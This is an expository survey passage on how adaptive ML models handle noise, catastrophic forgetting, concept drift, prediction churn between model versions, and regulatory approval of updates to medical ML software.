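Noise can also do lasting damage. Suppose the vigilance is 0.9 and email A arrives again, but a fault hides its prize offer. The three remaining features match A's stored pattern perfectly, so the pattern permanently loses the prize feature. When the intact email returns, its match is only 3/4, which is below the vigilance, so the network creates another category for it. In an LMS filter, the effect of one bad reading would fade with further updates.

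Someone also has to choose the threshold, though later ART networks that learn from labels adjust it themselves. They start with low vigilance and, after a wrong prediction, raise it just enough to reject the category that caused the error. If B is genuine and the network has put it in A's category of spam, vigilance rises to just above 3/4 and B gets its own category. Mislabelled examples trigger the same search, however, so they create categories too.

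Carpenter and Grossberg report good results with these networks on standard tests. One version recognised letters with 96% accuracy, against 82% for a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection. But the letter data do not drift, so the comparison doesn't show how well the network would perform on a changing stream.

ART suits virtual drift, where the old answers remain right, but it suits real drift less well because the network cannot discard outdated categories. The talk notes *The Stability Plasticity Dilemma* object that ART adds new neurons and does not allow forgetting. Grossberg accepts that some learning must involve forgetting. The settings that guided an infant's arm would be harmful in an adult, so he assigns movement control to a different kind of learning, which overwrites its old values.

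### Catastrophic interference

Most neural networks of the late 1980s learned by backpropagation, which passes the error at the output back through the layers and adjusts every weight that contributed to it. All examples share one set of weights, which lets the network give sensible answers to new inputs. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that this sharing can also make a network lose what it learned from earlier examples when it then trains on new ones.

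In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) describe a network they trained to add. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with 2,600 connections between the layers. A sum such as 1 + 3 switched on three input units for each digit and one for the plus sign. Neighbouring digits shared two of their three units.

The network practised the 17 sums that contain a 1 until it made no mistakes, and then practised only the 17 sums that contain a 2. Its accuracy on the first set fell to 57% after one run through the second set and to 30% after two. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy fell to 1% after about ten learning trials and to zero after fifteen.

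The data contained no noise, and the correct answer to each sum stayed the same throughout. The network was large enough, because it learned all the sums when they came in random order. McCloskey and Cohen also varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the length of training, but none of these changes removed the effect.

People forget much more gradually than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned a list that paired nonsense syllables such as "dax" with adjectives, then a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. McCloskey and Cohen gave their network a version of this task, with an extra input that indicated which list was being tested, so that it could in principle have kept both answers. At the point in training where people still remembered about half of the first list, the network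 had lost nearly all of it.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that learned to reproduce each item they studied. As these networks learned more, they did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones, and often got worse. French describes a later explanation, that a network trained to reproduce enough patterns can reproduce almost anything, so everything looks familiar. Such a network could not replace ART's vigilance test, which depends on recognising that an input is new.

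Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the problem less serious than it looked. They repeated the arithmetic experiment with two non-overlapping sets of 16 sums, the ones and the twos. The average number of ones sums answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one round of training on the twos and to 2.8 after five. But the network relearned the ones quickly. Once accuracy on them had fallen to 12.5%, three rounds of retraining raised it to 86.3% and five rounds to 97.5%. The network also relearned the ones faster than it could learn a new set of sums with 3. The weights must still have held information about the old sums that the test of retention did not detect. The researchers added that children still encounter the ones after they start on the twos.

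French notes that later work found cases where the knowledge is harder to recover. The objection also matters less for a deployed model than for a theory of childhood learning, because the model cannot choose which examples it trains on. If a type of fraud disappears for six months, the stream contains no examples of it, and the model may miss the first cases when it returns, even if it would relearn them quickly.

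### Why shared weights interfere

The LMS rule shows how an update for one example alters the answer to another. Suppose the model has just made an error e on example B. The rule adds μ · e · x_B to the weights, so the prediction for another example, A, changes by

μ · e · (x_A · x_B)

The term in brackets measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they share no active units, the term is zero and A's prediction does not change. In the arithmetic network, the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 each have seven active units and share six of them. In a linear model with a step size of 0.1, an error of 1 on 2 + 3 would move the output for 2 + 3 by 0.7 and the output for 1 + 3 by 0.6.

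Halving the step size halves both numbers, so with each update the model forgets half as much but also learns half as much. Smaller steps average out noise, but not interference. When old and new examples alternate, errors on the old ones correct the weights, and the model can find values that suit both. During a block of new examples, the model gets no such corrections. The same formula applies to the last layer of a backpropagation network, with the activity of the hidden units in place of the inputs. The earlier layers change as well, and French adds that even a small change in the weights can sometimes change a network's behaviour abruptly.

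ART avoids the problem because an update changes only the weights of the category that passed the check. French's own method only reduced the overlap, by strengthening the most active hidden units for each example and weakening the others, so that different examples relied on different units. Forgetting fell considerably as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. However, networks with such sparse codes tend to generalise less well to new inputs, because the overlap that causes interference also lets a network apply what it learns from one example to similar ones.

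Other remedies kept the sharing and changed the training. Rehearsal mixes stored examples with the new ones. When the old examples were no longer available, Anthony Robins (1995) fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and used these pairs as substitutes. They worked less well than real examples but still greatly reduced forgetting. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington (1993) found that interference disappeared in domains with regular structure if the network had first trained on a random sample from the domain, since later examples then resembled what it had already learned. Deep networks still forget catastrophically when they train on something new, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), and later remedies include separate parameters for new knowledge and penalties on changes to important weights.

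By 1990, there were two explanations for why an adapting model becomes unstable. One was noise in the newest data, and the other was interference through shared weights, which can happen without noise. When the old answers are still correct, retraining on the same examples in random order can show which one is responsible. If the lost accuracy returns, the data were good enough and the order in which they arrived caused the loss.

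## Drifting data streams, from 1986: how much of the past to keep

The networks in the debate over catastrophic interference learned facts that never changed, such as 1 + 3 = 4. When the right answers do change, a learner must also decide which old examples still count. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, posed this problem for weather prediction. A low barometer does not always mean rain, and after a volcanic eruption the usual signs of rain may stop predicting it. A failed prediction can therefore be noise, which the learner should ignore, or the start of a change, which it should follow.

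Their program, STAGGER, gave each possible sign of rain two weights, one for how much its presence raised the odds of rain and one for how much its absence lowered them. It calculated both from counts of how often the sign had been right and wrong. *Beyond incremental processing* (1986), by the same two researchers, explains how STAGGER separated noise from drift by the kind of error. A leaking rain gauge reads too low on some days but never too high, and more errors of that one kind did not change the program's rules. A new kind of error made the program go back and revise them. The method could not handle random noise, which produces errors of both kinds.

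STAGGER worked from running counts, so it dropped a briefly trained rule more readily than a well-trained one, as animals do. An average over all past data behaves the same way. The next email can move a spam rate estimated from ten emails by up to nine percentage points, but one estimated from 10,000 by only a hundredth of a point. As the data accumulate, the estimate becomes steadier and loses its plasticity, like an adaptive filter whose step size shrinks to zero.

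A sliding window keeps only the latest n examples. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) points out that a narrow window holds too few examples for a stable rule, while a wide one slows the reaction to drift. Widmer and Kubat's program FLORA2 adjusted the window's length as it ran. If accuracy was below 70% and falling, or if the rules had become long compared with the number of examples they covered, it dropped the oldest 20% of the window. If the rules were stable, it kept the length fixed, and otherwise it let the window grow. On three artificial concepts that replaced one another every 40 examples, accuracy fell sharply at each change and soon climbed back towards 100%.

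The next version, FLORA3, also stored old rules in case they became accurate again. When the three concepts returned a second and third time, it recovered faster than FLORA2. But it did worse than FLORA2 the first time the third concept appeared, because it could wrongly bring back an old rule, and noise and slow drift also disrupted it. Widmer and Kubat warn that methods built to react to the first signs of drift may over-react to noise, becoming unstable and inaccurate. The earlier versions had demoted a rule after a single counterexample. FLORA4 instead kept using a rule as long as its accuracy was, with high statistical confidence, above the share of all examples in the class it predicted.

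### The best length for a window

The 70% and 20% in FLORA2 were settings that worked on its test problems. Learning theorists have worked out how long a window should be if the speed of drift is known. Suppose that single observations typically miss the truth by 1, so that the average of n of them misses by about 1/√n. Suppose also that the truth can move by up to D from one example to the next. The oldest example in the window may then be out of date by nD, and the total error is roughly

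error = 1/√n + nD

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where the two changes cancel, that is, where 1/(2n^(3/2)) = D, which gives

n = (1/(2D))^(2/3)

At this window length, the sampling term is (2D)^(1/3) and the drift term is half of that, so the error is about 1.9 · D^(1/3). If D is 0.00001, the truth moves by at most 0.01 in 1,000 examples, and the best window holds about 1,360 examples.

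| Window length | Error from sampling | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 680 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 1,360 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 2,720 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

Because of the cube root, drift that is eight times as fast only doubles the error, though it cuts the best window to a quarter of its length. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace this law to work from the 1990s, which also showed that no method can beat it in the worst case. For a classifier, the error grows as (νD)^(1/3), where ν measures how flexible the family of models is. A family with eight times the ν needs a window twice as long and still has twice the error.

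As with the adaptive filter, predictions near the best setting can be made steadier with little added error. When a new example arrives, the average moves by the difference between the newest and the oldest example, divided by n. Doubling the window from its best length halves these steps and raises the total error by only 14%. Unlike with the LMS filter, an odd example moves the prediction twice, once when it enters the window and again n updates later when it leaves.

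The rule assumes the worst case, in which every change goes in the same direction. If changes of typical size D go up or down at random, the best window grows to about 173,000 examples, with an error near 0.003. An operator who knows how fast the data drift but not whether the changes all go the same way could therefore choose a window over a hundred times too long or too short.

### Detectors and false alarms

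The best window also changes over time if drift comes in bursts. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, a method that recalculates the length of the window from the data inside it. It can monitor any number between 0 and 1, such as a record of whether each prediction was wrong (1) or right (0). Whenever a value arrives, ADWIN splits the window into an older and a newer part in many different ways and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than chance allows, it drops old values. With n₀ values in the older part, n₁ in the newer part and n in total, the basic version of the test sets the limit at

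√[ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) / 2 ]

The user chooses δ, an upper bound on the probability of a cut at any one step when nothing has changed. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but slower detection of real changes. Suppose a model has had an error rate of 10% over 10,000 examples and then gets worse. The table shows how many new examples must arrive before the expected difference exceeds the limit.

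| δ | Error rises to 30% | Error rises to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 164 | 3,590 |
| 0.01 | 194 | 4,520 |
| 0.001 | 224 | 5,600 |

Making δ a hundred times stricter delays the alarm by 60 examples for a rise of twenty points and by about 2,000 for a rise of five. The size of the change matters far more, since the smaller rise takes over twenty times as long to detect. A variant of the test that uses the variance measured in the window reacts sooner when errors are rare, but it has the same tradeoff.

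Even a correct alarm concentrates volatility in one moment. Just before ADWIN detects the rise to 30%, 98% of its window is still old data, so a model fitted to that window has hardly changed. When ADWIN then cuts the window, the model jumps to the new data.

A false alarm causes a similar jump by throwing away good data. If it cuts the window of 1,360 examples from the earlier table to the latest 100, the sampling error rises from 0.027 to 0.1. If those 100 examples are an ordinary sample, the estimate typically moves by about 0.096, some 90 times as far as in a normal update. But the alarm went off because recent data looked unusual, so the sample is probably not ordinary and the real jump tends to be larger. The estimate then needs 1,260 more examples to regain its former precision. Cutting the window by 20%, as FLORA2 does, raises the sampling error by only 12%, but after a real change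 it leaves most of the old data until further cuts remove them.

Žliobaitė's *Adaptive Training Set Formation* (2010) gives reasons why it is hard to discard a model and train a new one. The time of a change isn't known in advance, a gradual change has no exact starting point, and data from after the change are scarce at first. Žliobaitė also distinguishes the time of the change from the best time to switch models. If a change makes the old estimate wrong by 0.05, a new estimate from n examples beats it only when 1/√n falls below 0.05, which takes more than 400 examples. Even a system that detects the change instantly should keep the old model until then. ADWIN keeps the newer part of its window when it cuts, so it already has those examples, whereas a system that resets the whole model on an alarm starts with none.

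### Restarting on a schedule

Another option is to restart the learner at fixed intervals without trying to detect changes. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) analyzes how well this can work. In each of T rounds, a learner picks a point, incurs a loss that depends on it, and receives a noisy signal of which direction would have reduced the loss. The loss function may change from round to round. Its total variation, V, is the sum, over consecutive rounds, of the largest change in loss at any point, so one big jump and a long slow drift can have the same V.

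The learner's regret is the extra cost it incurs compared with a strategy that knows every cost function in advance and moves to the lowest-cost point in each round. Comparing the learner with the best fixed point would be too lenient. In one of their examples, the lowest-cost point is 0 for the first half of the rounds and 1 for the second half, so the best fixed point is 0.5, which is wrong in every round.

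The restart method runs an ordinary online learner for a batch of B rounds, then starts it afresh. Within a batch, the learner's regret against the best fixed point grows as √B, and there are T/B batches, which adds up to T/√B. The best fixed point itself goes out of date within each batch, and this costs at most about 2BV in all. The two amounts balance when B is close to (T/V)^(2/3), and the total regret then grows as

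V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can make regret grow more slowly on this class of problems. The result is another form of the window rule, with the average change per round, V/T, in place of D, so the regret per round grows as D^(1/3) and the batch length as (1/D)^(2/3). With a million rounds and V = 10, D is again 0.00001 and the batch is about 2,150 rounds long. If the cost functions all curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, the regret falls to the order of √(VT). If V grows in proportion to T, the regret per round does not shrink as the learner runs longer.

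A restart need not be disruptive, because the guarantee holds wherever each batch begins, including at the point where the last one ended. The gradient method they analyse keeps its step size constant within each batch, so restarting from the last point changes nothing, and the method is gradient descent with a constant step size proportional to (V/T)^(1/3). They prove separately that this constant step achieves the same rate. The step size makes the model forget old data, so the model never needs to return to an arbitrary starting point.

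Both versions require V and T in advance. Besbes and colleagues give an example of how a wrong guess at V affects a learner that sees only noisy costs. Suppose the learner is tuned for a constant V of 1 but the true V is T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million rounds. The guaranteed regret is then of order T^(11/12) instead of T^(3/4) with correct tuning, or ten times as much for a million rounds. They left open how far a method could adapt without knowing V.

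### Adapting continuously or after an alarm

If a constant step does as well as a restart in theory, detectors may be unnecessary. Read (2018) argues this in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, against the methods that then dominated the field, which were collections of Hoeffding trees. These decision trees grow as data arrive and add a split only when there is enough statistical evidence for it. They have no natural way to forget, so a detector has to remove a tree, or one of its branches, after a change.

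Read observes that drift makes examples depend on one another in time. Once the relation between inputs and answers has changed, the next example will probably follow the new relation. A learner can therefore track the relation as it changes, which gradient descent does if its step size stays well above zero, but a drift detector reacts only after errors have increased. Resetting a model after an alarm discards outdated information, but the new model learns from few examples and is noisier, so designers average many trees to reduce the noise. During long drift, alarms become more frequent, so the trees are younger and noisier, and more of them are needed.

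Read compared the test-then-train accuracy of three advanced methods. The first was gradient descent on products of up to three input features, which lets a linear model draw curved boundaries. The second was a forest of 100 Hoeffding trees with ADWIN detectors. The third was a nearest-neighbour method that predicts from the most similar stored examples and adjusts its own memory. In the rotating stream, the boundary between the classes turned slightly with every example.

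| Data stream | Gradient descent | Forest with detectors | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity market (real) | 85.9% | 86.2% | 79.8% |
| Forest cover types (real) | 92.6% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| RTG (artificial) | 81.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| Rotating boundary (artificial) | 95.1% | 93.6% | 96.0% |

Gradient descent beat the forest on both artificial streams, but the forest was slightly ahead on both real ones. The difference in running time was clearer, with the forest taking ten or more times as long in some cases. Read acknowledges that faster implementations of the trees exist, that other tree methods should be tested, and that sudden, gradual and mixed drift need more work. The results therefore show that continuous adaptation can match detect-and-reset in much less running time, but not that it is usually more accurate.

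Read did not measure volatility, and the two approaches spread it differently over time. A model that changes only after an alarm gives the same answers throughout a calm period, then changes many at once, and someone can check the replacement before it goes live. A model that adapts continuously changes a little at every update, even in calm periods when there is no drift to follow. It also keeps whatever the old and new relations have in common, which a full reset discards. That advantage disappears after a sudden change that leaves little in common, and Read accepts that detectors suit this case. Raising the step size after an alarm, as described for adaptive filters, speeds up the reaction without discarding anything.

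### Methods that tune themselves

Window lengths, batch lengths and step sizes all depend on the speed of drift, which nobody knows in advance and which is often impossible to estimate because each moment supplies a single example. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window without estimating that speed. It starts with the newest example and keeps doubling the window, at each stage comparing the estimate from the latest r examples with the estimate from the latest 2r. If the difference is at most four times a bound on the sampling error at r, doubling the window cannot do much harm, so the algorithm continues. If the difference is larger, the data must have drifted within the latest 2r examples, and the algorithm stops at r.

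Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift. When there is no drift, the window keeps growing and not knowing this adds negligible error. The constants are large, however. If the sampling bound for r examples is 1/√r, the algorithm tolerates a difference of 0.2 between the latest 400 and the latest 800 examples. For a spam rate, the older 400 emails would have to differ from the newer 400 by 40 percentage points before the window stopped growing at 400. The method also has to find the largest disagreement between the two windows over a family of models. Mazzetto and Upfal show how to do this for binary classification and linear regression, but it can be hard for other families.

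The algorithm also has to know beforehand how much doubling the window reduces the sampling error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) removes this requirement for one task, estimating how often each category occurs. Its algorithm calculates a bound on the sampling error from the data and considers only window lengths at which that bound gets smaller.

These guarantees cover accuracy but not volatility. Because the window in Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm is always a power of two, a borderline comparison can switch it from 1,024 examples to 512 in a single update. An average over the window would then typically move more than twenty times as far as in a normal update, even if the data had not drifted.

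Some recent methods weight old data against new instead of choosing a window. In *OLC-WA*, Abu Shaira, Feng and colleagues (2025) fit one classifier to the newest small batch and blend it with a classifier that represents the past. A built-in detector estimates the size of a drift and adjusts the weights of the blend accordingly. The researchers report accuracy within 1 to 3% of models trained on all the data at once when nothing drifts, and 10 to 25% above leading online methods under drift. They call the method free of hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the step size that someone has to tune, but the user still chooses the probability of a false alarm. At 0.10 the method treats subtle changes as drift, and at 0.01 it ignores more of them. The user therefore still has to trade volatility against lag, though with a setting that is easier to understand than a step size.

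A self-tuning method judges its settings by its past performance on the stream. Zaichyk (2025) shows in *Learning under Distributional Drift* that this evidence has a limit, because the gap between performance on T past examples and performance on the next one is of order 1/√T plus the average drift per example. More data reduce only the first term. Zaichyk also proves that drift effects the size of the second term can be impossible to identify from the results alone. The analysis includes drift that the model itself causes, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes. Faster adaptation can then add to the drift, and a method that responds by adapting faster still may end up tracking changes it caused.

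## Prediction churn in deployed models, from 2016: staying close to the last model and validating each snapshot

Methods for drifting streams control how fast a model follows the data, and changes in its predictions are a by-product. Engineers who launch a new version of a classifier every few weeks care about how many predictions change, because each change may surprise a user and takes work to check. In 2016 Cormier and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a way to train a new version that reduces unnecessary churn, meaning prediction changes beyond the minimum that the change in accuracy requires.

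### Training partly towards the old predictions

Their method changes the labels that the new version trains on. Suppose the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for genuine mail, and the old model gives each email a score f between −1 and 1, whose sign is its prediction. The new model then trains on these targets:

target = α · f + (1−α) · y, if the old prediction was right

target = ε · y, if the old prediction was wrong

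Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 0.5 and a spam email has the label 1. If the old model scored the email 0.4, the target is 0.7, halfway between the old score and the label. If the old model scored it −0.2, the target is 0.5, which has the correct sign but is weaker than the label. These targets keep the new model near the old one where the old one was right, while still pushing it to correct the old one's errors.

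The researchers also prepared the first version for later changes. They trained a chain of 30 models, each on a random 80% of the data with a few input features removed, and each partly to match the predictions of the model before it. They then trained the first launched version partly to match the predictions of the last model in the chain.

They tested both ideas on three public datasets with three learning algorithms each. The second version of each model had 25% more training examples than the first and three to seven more features. Training towards the old predictions reduced churn in all nine combinations, by 14% to 46%, with an average of 25%. Adding the chain raised the average reduction to 28%. Without the chain, the second version's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points lower to 0.2 points higher than with ordinary retraining.

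Less churn should also make an improvement easier to prove. The researchers calculated the chance that labelling 100 changed predictions would show a significant improvement.

| Dataset and algorithm | Churn compared with ordinary retraining | Accuracy gain, ordinary → stabilised | Chance of showing the gain, ordinary → stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomao, ridge regression | 54% | 0.3 → 0.3 points | 27% → 49% |
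| Twitter Buzz, support vector machine | 70% | 0.1 → 0.1 | 42% → 87% |
| Twitter Buzz, random forest | 86% | 0.2 → 0.1 | 42% → 16% |
| News Popularity, random forest | 69% | 0.6 → 0.2 | 9% → 6% |

In the first two rows, the accuracy gain remained and became easier to detect. With the random forests, stabilisation removed much of the gain along with the churn, and the improvement became harder to detect. So a lower churn figure means little unless the accuracy gain is reported with it.

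### Low churn as a constraint

Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, restated the goal as a constrained problem: make the new model as accurate as possible while keeping its average difference from the old one below a limit. Counting changed classes is hard to optimise, so they measured the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. They proved that, if the new model can take any form, the best solution is

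h = λ · p + (1−λ) · g

where g is the old model's probability for a class, p the true probability, and λ a number between 0 and 1. Tightening the limit on churn makes λ smaller.

A model reaches this solution if it trains on labels mixed in the same proportions, with weight λ on the true label and 1−λ on the old model's probabilities. Engineers already knew this technique as distillation and mostly used it to transfer what a large model has learned to a smaller one. Distillation makes the constrained problem easy to solve, because engineers can train with several values of λ and keep the most accurate model whose churn is low enough.

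Distillation uses the old probabilities on every example, whereas the 2016 method uses them only where the old prediction agrees with the label. Suppose emails of a certain kind are spam 60% of the time, and the old model already gives them the best possible prediction, 60%. Under distillation the average target is 60% at every λ, so the prediction stays the same. Under the 2016 rule, adapted to probabilities and with both settings at 1, the emails labelled spam get a target of 60% and those labelled genuine get a target of 0%. The average is 36%, so the new model would move all these emails to the inbox and be wrong more often.

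That distortion disappears when both settings are 0.5, the default in 2016. Jiang and colleagues tried those values too, so the distortion can't fully explain why distillation did better in their experiments. In each experiment, the old model was trained on 1,000 examples and the new one on the same 1,000 plus 1,000 more. For each method, the researchers report the lowest churn among settings that gave models at least as accurate as one retrained from scratch.

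| Dataset | Retrained from scratch | Started from the old parameters | 2016 method | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 52.0% | 47.6% | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 32.1% | 26.9% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| Bank (tabular records) | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 5.6% |

The churn on photographs is so high partly because 1,000 examples are too few to learn the task well. The researchers also chose the settings by test results, which an operator cannot do, so a real deployment would probably gain somewhat less. Distillation also needs a good enough old model to copy. It was the best method in 84% of the tests with small fully connected networks, but in only 52% when the old model had seen 100 examples.

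### Keeping both versions

For a user who has learned when to trust a model, the harmful changes are the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, showed that training alone may not be able to prevent these errors. They trained a network on 1,000 images and adjusted each update so that, if small enough, it would not raise the error on any image. The network still began to misclassify some images it had previously got right. A new model that matches the old one on an example partway through training may therefore no longer match it at the end.

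Their alternative trains the new model freely and keeps the old one running beside it. For each input, the system serves the old model's prediction unless the new model is more confident, both at the end of training and on average during it. Compared with always serving the new model, this can remove losses but never add them, because a correct old answer can turn wrong only where the system switches to the new model. It also removes some wins. They prove that a version using only the final confidence is at least as accurate as the new model if both models' confidence matches how often they are right.

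On CIFAR-10, losses fell from 6.4% of test images with ordinary retraining to 4.4% with distillation and 2.0% with the combination. On film reviews, the figures were 6.4%, 5.0% and 2.2%. Averaging the predictions of several networks came closest to the combination, with losses of 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% on film reviews, but it needs several networks for each version, including the one already in use.

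Combining the two models doubles the compute needed for each prediction. Adam and colleagues also tested only a single update, as is usual in this field. After a second update, the operator must either keep a third model or compare the newest one with a model whose answers users did not always see.

### Churn from the training sample alone

Retraining a model can change many of its predictions even when the data hasn't drifted. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained chemistry classifiers on nine datasets, for example to predict whether a drug candidate is toxic. They trained each classifier ten times on different random resamples of the same training set. Two runs typically differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, but they disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8% of the test molecules. If a laboratory used such a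 model to choose which molecules to make, retraining it would change what the chemists make next.

Averaging five networks trained on the same resample did not reliably reduce this churn. Averaging five trained on different resamples cut it by 40 to 54% without loss of accuracy, but took five times the computation. The churn comes from which examples happened to be in the training set, and only averaging across different resamples evens out that variation.

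Prastalo and Jablonka's method trains two networks on different resamples of the training data and penalises differences between their predictions. It cut churn by a median of 65%, but doubled the computation and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. With a penalty strength that suited small networks, a large pretrained image network lost 26 points of accuracy until the researchers made the penalty much weaker.

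The 8 to 22% probably overstates the churn from an ordinary update, because two resamples share only about 40% of the training examples, whereas a real update usually keeps most of the old data and adds some. Ranking the unstable cases may be more useful than knowing the total. With one extra retraining, a laboratory could rank its predictions by instability, and the most unstable 30% would contain 48 to 83% of the flips. Watson-Daniels and colleagues similarly found that disagreement among equally good models at launch helps predict later churn. Neither method detects errors that every version shares, and Prastalo and Jablonka warn that stability alone can't distinguish a wrong model from a right one.

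### What churn adds to the cost of a test

Snapshot validation means testing a candidate model against the serving model before replacing it. The candidate can run in the background on live inputs while users see only the serving model's answers, which Adam and colleagues say Tesla does under the name "shadow mode". Evaluators then find the true answers and compare the two models on the same examples.

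In such a paired comparison, give each example +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the serving model is right, and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the average of these numbers is the accuracy gain d, and their variance is C − d², where C is the churn. Examples on which the models agree add nothing, so the churn is almost the only source of noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the average has to be about 2.49 standard errors above zero. This requires

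n = 6.2 · (C − d²) / d²

examples, where 6.2 is 2.49 squared. Only the changed predictions, a share C of these examples, need labels.

| Churn | Examples to detect a 1-point gain | Changed predictions to label | Examples to detect a half-point gain | Changed predictions to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 25 | 4,900 | 100 |
| 5% | 3,100 | 150 | 12,400 | 620 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 620 | 24,700 | 2,500 |
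| 20% | 12,400 | 2,500 | 49,500 | 9,900 |

Detecting the same gain with four times the churn takes four times as many examples and sixteen times as many labels. At 19% churn the formula gives about 2,200 labels, more than double the almost 1,000 that Cormier and colleagues calculated for the same case. With their number of labels, the expected result just reaches significance, so the test has only about an even chance of detecting the gain.

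The formula also shows when reducing churn is worthwhile. If a method halves the churn but also halves the gain, the evaluators need as many labels as before and twice as many examples. The random forests in 2016 roughly followed this pattern, with gains that shrank faster than their churn.

### How a series of approved updates can make a model worse

Proving that a candidate is better takes substantial resources, so an operator may require only that it is not noticeably worse. This rule is reasonable for a single update, but repeated use can degrade a model through a series of small losses that each pass the test. Statisticians call this effect bio-creep in drug trials, where each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one.

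*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates automatic approval of updates to software that diagnoses a disease. At each step a manufacturer proposes a new version, and a policy approves or rejects it using data collected after the proposal. The policy measures sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure is more than 5 points lower and at least one is higher.

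In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed updates designed to cause bio-creep for 200 steps. Each update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures swapping roles at each update. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved, ten steps at a time. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times and averaged the results.

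| Approval policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Final sensitivity | Rise, then swings: updates approved | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

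In the steady decline, comparing each update with the last approved version lowered sensitivity by 7 points and specificity by as much. Comparing with the first version prevented this, but in the other simulation it left the software about 5 points less sensitive than the other two updating policies did, because the original was so weak that almost any update beat it. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. In the worst stretch of 15 steps, comparing with the last version led to 1.2 bad approvals in the steady decline, and comparing with the first led to 6.3 in the other simulation. The policy in the bottom row led to none in either simulation.

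That policy compares a candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and rejects it at the first unacceptable comparison. In the steady decline, the second harmful update passes against its predecessor but fails against the original, because neither measure is higher than at the start.

A test at the 5% level approves an unacceptable candidate up to one time in twenty, so testing 200 such candidates could produce ten bad approvals by chance. The policy therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals in any stretch of 15 steps to 0.2. Each new test uses part of this error budget, and the policy restores that part once the test is far enough in the past. If the budget had to last forever, the tests would eventually become so strict that even good updates failed. A variant adds to the budget whenever an update proves better than the previous benchmark.

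The safeguards delay good updates. When the manufacturer retrained on a growing dataset, nearly every proposal was an improvement, and approving all of them gave an average sensitivity of 92% over the 40 steps. The policy with safeguards averaged 83%, though both ended above 95%. Feng and colleagues conclude that neither the policy nor its variant can limit errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest experts could review the software every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

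### Change plans for medical software

Their study responded to a 2019 FDA discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, had approved only algorithms that stay fixed after approval, and it reviewed later updates separately. The paper proposed that a company describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will check them. Once the agency approved this plan, the company could deploy those changes without further review. Feng and colleagues point out that the proposal did not specify how to test an update. In December 2020 the agency began a research project with Feng on that question, which it describes in *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*.

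The FDA issued draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and replaced it on 4 December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*; Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The current final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), is dated 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025). The guidance lets a manufacturer update a device's AI functions without a new application for each change that its plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). It also sets out what a plan must contain and which changes still need a new submission.

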